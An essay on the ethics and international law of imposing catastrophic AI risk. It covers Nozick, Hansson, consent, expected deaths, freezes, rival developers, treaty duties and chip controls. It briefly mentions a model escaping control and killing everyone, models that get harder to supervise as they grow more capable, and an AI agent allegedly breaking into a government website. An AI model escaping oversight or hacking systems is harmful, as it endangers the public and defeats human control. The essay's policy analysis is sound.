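Not all risks are wrong, so a duty not to endanger people needs an account of which dangers are acceptable. Matthew Platkin, the lawyer who filed the nonprofits' complaint, said that it is illegal to release products a company knows are "unsafe in any respect", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. But every car and kitchen knife is unsafe in some respect. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström similarly notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that whenever he crosses a street, there is a minute chance he will start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

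### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Robert Nozick took up this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. His theory gives individuals strong rights and leaves the state very little to do, so a company that wants to escape regulation could hardly hope for a friendlier philosopher. He saw three ways to treat an act that might violate someone's rights:

- prohibit it, and punish anyone who does it even if nobody gets hurt
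- allow it if the person who does it compensates anyone he actually harms
- allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them

Nozick gave several reasons not to rely only on compensation after the event. If people could break others' arms as long as they paid afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and those whose arms were never broken would receive nothing for that fear. Payment afterwards also gives the risk-taker all the gains. Full compensation returns the victim to where she started, but if the risk-taker had asked her first, she could have demanded a share of the gains.

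Compensating victims afterwards is no use if an AI kills everyone, and paying everyone in advance is possible only for tiny risks. Suppose each person would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, a little less than the value American agencies put on such a risk. Paying 8 billion people would then cost $80 billion for a single release. A 2% risk is 20,000 times as great, so at the same rate each person would get $200,000, for a total of $1.6 quadrillion, well over ten times what the world produces in a year. Most people would want even more than that for so large a risk, so compensation is impractical and prohibition is the remaining option.

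Nozick thought that people who prohibit a risky act for their own safety must sometimes compensate the person they stop. His example was an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, which puts him at a serious disadvantage because driving is an ordinary part of life. But he thought no compensation was owed to people who want to play Russian roulette on others or use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because almost nobody does these things as a normal part of life. Training a frontier model seems closer to the manufacturing process, since only a few companies do it. The public could probably stop a dangerous training run without owing the developer anything under Nozick's principles.

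Nozick could not say how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. He thought that line was hard to draw in theories of natural rights, including his own.

### Hansson's fair system of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the claim that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken literally, that right would make life in society impossible, so he argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is nevertheless acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

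In traffic, for example, every driver endangers the others, and each accepts this in exchange for being able to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. A town may accept some danger from a factory that makes medicines, while the factory's workers accept some danger from the town's lorries. George Fletcher's similar principle of reciprocal risk determines who pays after an accident, whereas Hansson asks whether anyone may impose the risk in the first place.

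Hansson's condition is stricter than a comparison of total costs and benefits. In its own suit against OpenAI, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, IBTimes UK reports. For Hansson, a net benefit would not be enough. A release that made 7 billion people richer but exposed the remaining billion to the same danger with nothing in return would still wrong that billion.

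A teacher in Lagos who plans her lessons with a free chatbot gets some benefit from AI development, but a company in California decides how much danger to expose her to, and neither she nor her government has any say. Drivers must pass a test, carry insurance and obey speed limits to protect other people, but the teacher has few comparable protections from frontier AI developers.

A developer could answer that the system in question is technological progress as a whole. Earlier generations accepted the risks of steam boilers and early vaccines, and people today are mostly better off for it. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in August, writing that each great advance had brought fear and then "greater prosperity, health, and freedom". But the risks of steam became tolerable partly because governments inspected boilers after some had exploded, and people can learn from a disaster this way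 only if some of them survive it. Humanity's survival of every earlier advance is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would be here to point it out if humanity had died out.

Hansson's view is a problem for a developer that rejects all safety rules. On this view, the company can justify exposing the teacher to danger only if a fair system limits the danger and gives her something in return. By staying outside every such system, the company loses its best possible justification for taking the risk, even though it never agreed to join one.

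### The public's missing consent

The simplest way to justify a risk to someone is to ask her first. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to open and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They would be mad to accept, but at least he asks. Häggström compares him with Altman, who had asked few or none of his 8 billion fellow humans before risking their lives.

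A doctor needs a patient's informed consent to operate, and the patient may refuse for any reason or none. Häggström doubts that this rule can extend to projects that affect millions of people, and cites a 2006 paper in which Hansson argued that consent without a right to opt out isn't informed consent. But when a project puts everyone at risk, a right to opt out would let any one person stop it.

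Suppose a new railway needs the consent of all 5,000 households along its route, and each is 99.9% likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1%. With 8 billion people, if only one in a million objected, there would be about 8,000 vetoes. Some people would refuse sincerely and others would hold out for money. A veto also protects only the people a project endangers. People who would suffer without the project, such as patients in a town where one neighbour has blocked a new hospital, cannot veto the status quo.

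Häggström concludes that AI companies need the population's collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought that none of this existed. It still doesn't exist on the scale his argument requires, because Americans make up only about 4% of the people in danger. Collective consent is also not quite equivalent to a patient's consent, because someone who votes against a project and loses has not agreed to it. If anything binds her, it is the authority of a fair vote.

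The lack of consent matters more when the people taking the risk have unusual views about which outcomes are good. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people at AI companies lean towards a form of utilitarianism that could accept human extinction if enough happy AI systems took our place. The essay relies on one researcher's estimates of how common such views are, which may be too high. But more ordinary preferences raise the same problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of human extinction from continuing to develop AI, because AI might save us from other disasters. He may reasonably accept that risk for himself, but his willingness doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on people who haven't agreed to it.

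### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström also calculates that a seemingly negligible one-in-a-million chance of a model killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He is wary of relying on this figure alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to strange conclusions. If one also counts the 10¹⁶ people who might live in future, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths.

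The figure of 8,000 could describe two very different situations. A model's slightly unreliable medical advice might give each person a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, or there might be a one-in-a-million chance that the model escapes control and kills everyone at once.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
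| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 999,999 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With separate risks, the number of deaths will almost certainly be within about 300 of 8,000. Those deaths would be terrible, but the world would learn from them and could withdraw the model. With a shared risk, there will probably be no deaths and therefore no warning. A shared risk also threatens families, countries and the human future, which would survive 8,000 deaths and which the expected number of deaths leaves out.

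Risks also add up from one release to the next. If each new model has an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power of *n*, which first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3%. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach 35 releases in under two years. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each release could have a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

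That calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk. Suppose instead that all the companies use the same training method, and there is a 2% chance that it produces systems nobody can control. If the first release would reveal the flaw, the next 34 add no risk, and the chance of surviving all of them is still 98%. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, and the risk may also grow as models improve. California's suit cites a report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

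### Complaints before and after the event

T. M. Scanlon's test, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, gives different results depending on when people object. Suppose the model with the slightly unreliable medical advice makes life a little more convenient for everybody. Before the release, each person can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of death, about the risk of driving a few hundred miles, which she could reasonably accept for the convenience. Afterwards, about 8,000 people are dead. Each of them lost her life so that others could save some time, and no gain in convenience justifies that.

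Judging complaints only by the outcome seems too strict, because it would make air travel wrong. Sooner or later an aeroplane kills someone on the ground, and her loss is greater than any single passenger's gain from a quicker journey. Judging complaints by the risk each person faced beforehand may be too lenient, because it lets a company impose near-certain deaths as long as it can't tell in advance who will die. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon mostly did not discount complaints for the improbability of the harm, but he has since moved towards judging them by the risk beforehand.

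Neither approach deals well with a very small shared risk. If we assess complaints beforehand, each person has the same complaint about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as about a medicine with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal side effect, although extinction is surely worse than the 8,000 deaths we would expect if everyone took the medicine. Afterwards, either nobody has been harmed or nobody is left to complain. If we consider the worst outcome regardless of its probability, even an ordinary act like crossing the street becomes impermissible for Häggström.

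The test is much clearer for risks as large as those executives mention. A 2% risk gives each person a 1 in 50 chance of dying. Anyone can reasonably reject a principle that lets a company impose that risk on them for the sake of better software, whichever way we judge their complaint.

### If nobody knows the odds

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or only $100 billion in losses. A company may object that such figures are guesses, and the researchers themselves warn that the numbers summarise beliefs and aren't measured frequencies. They also cite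 an earlier tournament whose forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

The disagreement among experts helps a developer less than it might seem to. If half of the well-informed experts put a risk at 0.1% and the other half at 10%, someone with no reason to favour either group should act as if it were about 5%. The sceptics would have to persuade almost all the other experts before that combined estimate became small.

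A company can't escape the duty by being more optimistic than its competitors. Otherwise Anthropic would be restricted because Amodei is worried, while Meta could release an equally dangerous model because Zuckerberg is confident. What a company may do has to depend on the available evidence. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them reported that this was very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but as Häggström points out, the people in charge did not know that, so the result doesn't show that they were right to go ahead.

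Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. I think that is right, because the developer chose to create the risk and knows the most about it. But the demand needs limits, because nobody can prove that a model will never do harm. If a court required such proof, a temporary freeze would become permanent.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also kill people. If a more capable model would help researchers find a cancer drug a year sooner, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die during a year-long freeze.

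Suppose that a year's freeze causes a million deaths in this way, or 1 in 8,000 of the people now alive. If we only count expected deaths, the freeze is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Amodei's 25% is 2,000 times that, although he was not talking only about extinction. But the freeze has to lower the risk, not just postpone it. If the companies spent the year waiting and then released the same models, the freeze would have caused a million deaths without making extinction less likely. The case for a freeze therefore depends on what safety researchers could achieve in that year.

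The patients have a strong claim, and Aaronson's argument that AI might prevent other disasters strengthens it. A woman with a fatal illness may sensibly choose an operation with a 2% chance of killing her, but she consents to that risk, and the operation endangers nobody else. A dangerous model would also endanger healthy people, including children who have decades to live without it. Researchers could still use every existing model during the freeze.

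### If rivals would build it anyway

Developers often say that stopping would achieve nothing because someone else would build the same thing. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Whether this is a good argument depends on whether one release replaces another or adds to it. Suppose a careful company's model has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 3% risk. If the careful company's release leads the rival not to release its model, the public faces a 2% risk instead of 3%. If both companies release their models and the risks are independent, the public faces nearly 5%. The second case seems more common, since AI companies usually answer a competitor's new model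 with one of their own. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues ranked this race among the most severe risks.

Even where the argument is factually correct, it may not excuse the company. In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs a job and can find one only in weapons research, which he thinks is wrong. If he refuses it, a keener man will take it and do more damage. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. An AI company is in a less sympathetic position than George because it very much wants to do the work and expects to make a fortune from it.

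The argument is also about what one company should do alone, whereas the nonprofits are asking for an order against five developers at once, so none could say that the other four would carry on. The companies might have trouble arranging a joint halt themselves. In September, four subscribers to their products accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The subscribers object only to rivals slowing down together, not to a company doing so on its own. A court order or a statute would remove this difficulty because the companies would be stopping under a legal requirement rather than by agreement.

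Developers that the order didn't cover could still carry on. *Do not accept*, a campaign website, replies that bitter rivals limited nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Those rivals negotiated their limits, so the example supports public agreements more than a freeze ordered by a single court. It doesn't support letting every developer do as it likes until all of them agree.

### A threshold, an audit and a deadline

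The duty not to endanger people already applies to developers that have agreed to no safety rules. If a developer's own evidence shows that a model has a 2% chance of killing everyone, it must not release the model, and officials may stop it from doing so. But the duty doesn't determine whether an acceptable risk is one in 10,000 or one in a billion, who should check the company's estimate, or whether they should have 30 days or 90 to do it. Conscientious companies could answer these questions differently, and the public would have no way to tell whether a company chose its answer in good faith or because it was convenient.

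The proposed freeze has similar gaps. If a new model is better at mathematics than the old one but worse at hacking, someone has to decide whether it is more capable. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, accepts that a pause must define which work stops, how anyone will verify it and what happens to a company that breaks it. He thinks this requires government inspections. The plaintiffs also want federal minimum standards, but a judge in San Francisco can't write them.

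A judge may be the right person to stop an imminent danger for a few months. Letting a judge set the permanent limit is harder to justify, because California's legislature considered frontier AI in SB 53 and chose not to set a maximum level of risk. If that was a mistake, the legislature or Congress is better placed to correct it, since people who disagree about how much danger to accept can vote for their legislators.

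A public body has to set the limit on risk, because no developer can set it properly alone. If the public will accept a total risk of 2% from 35 releases, a company that allows itself 2% for one model has used the whole allowance. Being careful with its own model isn't enough, because how much risk it may take depends on how much the others are taking.

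## Developers in countries outside the agreement

Even if Congress set a limit on risk for every American developer, a laboratory in China would not have to follow it. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run the models. Suppose a laboratory that publishes its weights has signed no safety agreement and works in a state that has joined none. It sells nothing in the EU, and its licence excludes European users, so it has not accepted the AI Act by entering the market. Copies of its models will still reach Europe, and crimes committed with them can harm people there.

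People in many countries use DeepSeek's chatbot, and in December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic safety commitments.

### China's rules and its talks with the United States

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep illegal content out of their services. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. *The International Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Sergeev, 2025) describes China's approach as the stricter one, aimed at systems that conflict with public policy, data rules or cybersecurity standards. But the 2023 rules do not apply to developers that offer no public service in mainland China, so a laboratory that only published weights for foreigners might fall outside them.

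China has no comprehensive AI law, although the government said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected a general slowdown and said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also opposes a slowdown but called for mandatory incident reporting.

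China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House version uses "Super Intelligence" where Beijing's uses "AI".

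In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, but it is not clear whether it took place. In December, Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

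Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

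These talks don't require any laboratory to test a model. The incident channel may be the most useful part, if the two governments can agree on what counts as an incident, as Gong urged them to. States can move quickly on incident reporting after a bad enough accident. They adopted a convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986.

### Treaties, custom and objectors

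Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI and has no duties under it unless it joins. If China and the United States agreed to limit the training of advanced models and India stayed out, the agreement would not bind India either.

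Article 38 of the Vienna Convention also allows a treaty rule to bind states that never joined the treaty, if the rule becomes customary international law. This happens when states generally follow the rule because they regard it as law. The United States, for example, never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as custom.

A rule becomes customary international law only if states follow it because they think it is law, which is often hard to show. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a method from a treaty that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held that the method had not become custom. States had used it, but there was no evidence that they thought the law required it. It would be similarly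 hard to show that testing AI models had become custom. California, the EU and China all make some developers assess some risks, but none of them seems to have done so because it thought international law required it.

A state can also avoid being bound by a new custom if it objects openly and consistently while the custom is forming. In the *Fisheries* case (1951), Britain argued that Norway could not claim bays more than ten miles wide at the mouth as its own waters. The ICJ found that the ten-mile limit was not a general rule and would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen could be part of a similar record of objection to a custom on AI. But objecting does not exempt a state from a rule that already exists, so his objection would come too late if an older duty covers dangerous AI.

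The exemption makes custom look a little like Simmons's board meeting, where members agreed to the new date by keeping quiet. The comparison fits poorly for states that became independent after 1945, because they inherited customs that had formed before they could object.

### From Trail Smelter to the climate opinion

The older duty most likely to cover AI comes from a dispute about air pollution. A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The United States took up the farmers' complaint, and Canada agreed to arbitration. In its final *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, the tribunal held that a country may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay compensation and make sure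 the smelter kept to emission limits, even though a private company had caused the pollution.

The ICJ applied a broader version of this idea in *Corfu Channel* (1949): a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors. The Court concluded that, regardless of who laid the mines, Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships.

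In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on their shared river, the International Court of Justice described prevention as a duty of due diligence. A state must make suitable rules, enforce them and monitor private operators. It must also assess in advance any project that could cause serious harm across a border. It doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will occur.

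On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's initiative (Withers, *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion On Climate Change*, 2025). The Court rejected several large emitters' argument that the climate treaties displaced the more general rules. IISD, an environmental research institute, reports that complying with the treaties is not necessarily enough to meet a state's other obligations, and that customary duties are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the treaties. Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* applies this to the United States, which is still bound by customary law after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement.

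The Court also said that an outsider may meet these duties by cooperating with the treaties' members in a way equivalent to membership. Otherwise, it has the full burden of showing that its own policies satisfy customary law. Meta put itself in a similar position under the AI Act when it refused to sign the code of practice.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* explains that due diligence includes regulating private companies. A state that fails to do this may have to stop the violation, promise not to repeat it and pay for the harm. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so even a state that has suffered no damage may demand that the violation stop. The International Court of Justice's opinion is not legally binding, but it describes customary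 international law, which binds states.

### Does the duty cover AI?

The best argument for extending the duty to AI is that it already covers harms other than smoke, such as the mines in *Corfu Channel*. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) argues that states need some collective action because harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction. AI is also in one respect easier to regulate than greenhouse gases, which come from hundreds of millions of cars, farms and furnaces. Only a small number of companies train the most capable models, and their governments know who they are.

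The climate opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence, so a state can't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger.

But the evidence about AI is much weaker than the evidence the judges had in these cases. The Trail tribunal used years of measurements of gas and damaged crops. Governments approve the main summaries of climate science, whereas experts on AI still disagree about whether an extreme danger exists. Harm from AI is also harder to trace to a state, because a laboratory in one country may publish a model, someone in another may remove its safeguards, and a third person may use it against a hospital somewhere else.

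States have already disagreed about whether a duty of due diligence extends to computer networks. A UN group of experts recommended that states not knowingly allow harmful cyber operations from their territory, but called this a voluntary norm. Britain and Israel have denied that a specific customary duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace. A court might likewise find no such duty for AI, where state practice has had even less time to develop.

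Figueroa (2025) raises a more basic objection in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that international law's categories do not match the economics and politics of AI because it has traditionally dealt mainly with the obligations of states. This is a good reason not to expect too much from international law. Still, Canada could control a private smelter, and China has shown that it can control its technology companies when it wants to.

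A narrow duty therefore seems easier to defend than a broad one. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines it knew were in its waters. If Chinese officials knew that a laboratory was about to publish a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and did nothing, it is hard to see why China should have a better excuse than Albania just because the danger was a file. But no court could derive from *Corfu Channel* a limit on computing power, or a duty to slow down because other countries have.

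The narrow duty would also apply to the United States. If California is right that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, Australia could reasonably ask what the US government had done to supervise OpenAI. The United States would have some difficulty dismissing the question, because it was the country that complained in the Trail dispute.

### What the laboratory itself owes

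International law mostly deals with the laboratory through its government. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and if China neglects its duty to regulate, the violation is China's, not the laboratory's. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), businesses themselves should respect human rights even where governments fail to require it, but the principles are not binding.

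A laboratory has its own moral duty not to expose strangers to serious danger, wherever they live. If its tests show that a model could help someone start an epidemic, publishing the weights is wrong, even if Chinese law allows it.

Publishing a model's weights calls for more caution than running the model on the company's own computers, because the company can't recall the copies. Users can also strip out the model's safeguards, so testing it only with them in place isn't enough.

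That does not mean all weights should be secret, because open models have benefits that a laboratory may count in favour of publishing. Hugging Face, for example, used an open Chinese model to investigate the July attack.

It is much harder to show that the laboratory has a duty to follow the foreign agreement just because it is the rule. The laboratory had no part in making the agreement and hasn't accepted its terms. Waldron's account of the duty to support just institutions also seems to require an institution with effective authority where the laboratory works, and the agreement doesn't set one up. So if the agreement's members want a safety report every quarter, the laboratory does nothing wrong by not sending one.

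A developer outside the agreement has some duty to help create fair common rules where none exist. Its government has a similar legal duty in climate law, where the Court recognised a duty to co-operate that more than 50 states and organisations had emphasised, according to Verfassungsblog. Neither duty requires anyone to accept whatever text other countries have drafted, but refusing to discuss the problem at all would be hard to reconcile with either.

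### Closing markets and withholding chips

The laboratory's own government has the clearest right to stop it. If that government does nothing, other states can still act on their own territory, for example by forbidding local companies to host the model or build it into products. They usually do not have to prove that the laboratory's home state broke international law, although trade agreements may limit such bans.

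Excluding a company from a market influences it only if it wants to sell there. If skipping safety tests saves a laboratory $40 million but exclusion would cost it $100 million in profit, it will probably run the tests. A laboratory that gives its model weights away and sells nothing in that market would lose no profit from exclusion.

Chip controls can affect such a laboratory earlier, while it is training a model. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented computing abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If the United States cut off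 both completely, China would lose about 40% of the forecast supply. With 60% of its chips, a laboratory would need about 150 days for a training run that would otherwise take 90, if nothing else changed. That delay would be serious, but the laboratory could still finish the run, and the cutoff would not affect weights that are already public.

The more basic fault of these controls as a way of enforcing safety rules is that they restrict a Chinese laboratory however carefully it tests its models, and it can't regain access by testing them better. TechRadar reports that Bessent has argued American laboratories must keep their technological advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. That may be a legitimate aim of national security policy, but a laboratory can't comply with or break a safety rule if its conduct makes no difference to how others treat it.

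The Montreal Protocol (1987), the treaty that protects the ozone layer, handled outsiders better. Its members banned trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls, but could exempt a non-member that they found to be in full compliance. An outsider that complied could therefore keep trading in those chemicals without joining. All UN member states eventually joined, so few had reason to use the exemption for long.

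### What treaty proposals would allow

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries whose AI regulation meets agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that use AI from uncertified countries and would not export chips or other AI inputs to them. Like the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, the body would assess governments rather than companies, so a careful laboratory would face these restrictions if its government failed to regulate other laboratories.

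In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a stricter draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, a common approximation of the computing used in training, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than three times the draft's limit but only about a thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

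The draft would let member states act against any state pursuing superintelligence or about to do so, including one that never joined. They would normally begin with sanctions, asset freezes or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize chips or destroy data centres by force.

Countries in the agreement need little legal justification to refuse to sell chips to a country outside it, but they would need far more to bomb that country's data centres. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and a treaty can't waive that protection for a state that hasn't signed it. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if it is reckless. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it said would produce weapons, and the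 Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

The moral case for force is stronger than the legal case, because people may sometimes stop a stranger from endangering their lives even if he has agreed to nothing. But they need good evidence of the danger, and the intervention must not create a worse one, as an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country easily could.

Article 34 doesn't prevent the Security Council from binding a state that has rejected a treaty, because UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States or China could veto a resolution on AI, so the Council could bind most outsiders but not either of those two against its will.

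### Rules made by a few states

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out governments that represent nearly four-fifths of humanity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked the rest to promise never to acquire any. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement that let the current leaders in AI keep their most capable models while forbidding everyone else to catch up would invite the same complaint.

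The November chip rules are a real example of the complaint. Exports of the affected chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Brazil without one.

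However, people in Brazil would have no say in the laboratory's release either. The objection that a few states are imposing rules on everyone has to be weighed against the risks that a few companies are imposing, including on citizens of countries outside the agreement. Stopping a release that would seriously endanger people in other countries doesn't require the consent of the government that failed to stop it. But countries could reasonably disagree about the exact computing limit or who inspects whose data centres, so states that were left out have a strong claim to a say in those choices.

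Xi has urged the United Nations to take the lead on AI, which would give more countries a voice. But whoever leads also needs the practical capacity to make and enforce rules over the main developers, which Risse calls "governance reach" in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. The United States and China have much more of it than the UN does, so they might reasonably act first, as long as they hold their own companies to the same limit and let other states help revise it. The draft by Scher and colleagues meets the first condition better than the chip rules do, because American and Chinese laboratories would have to stop too.
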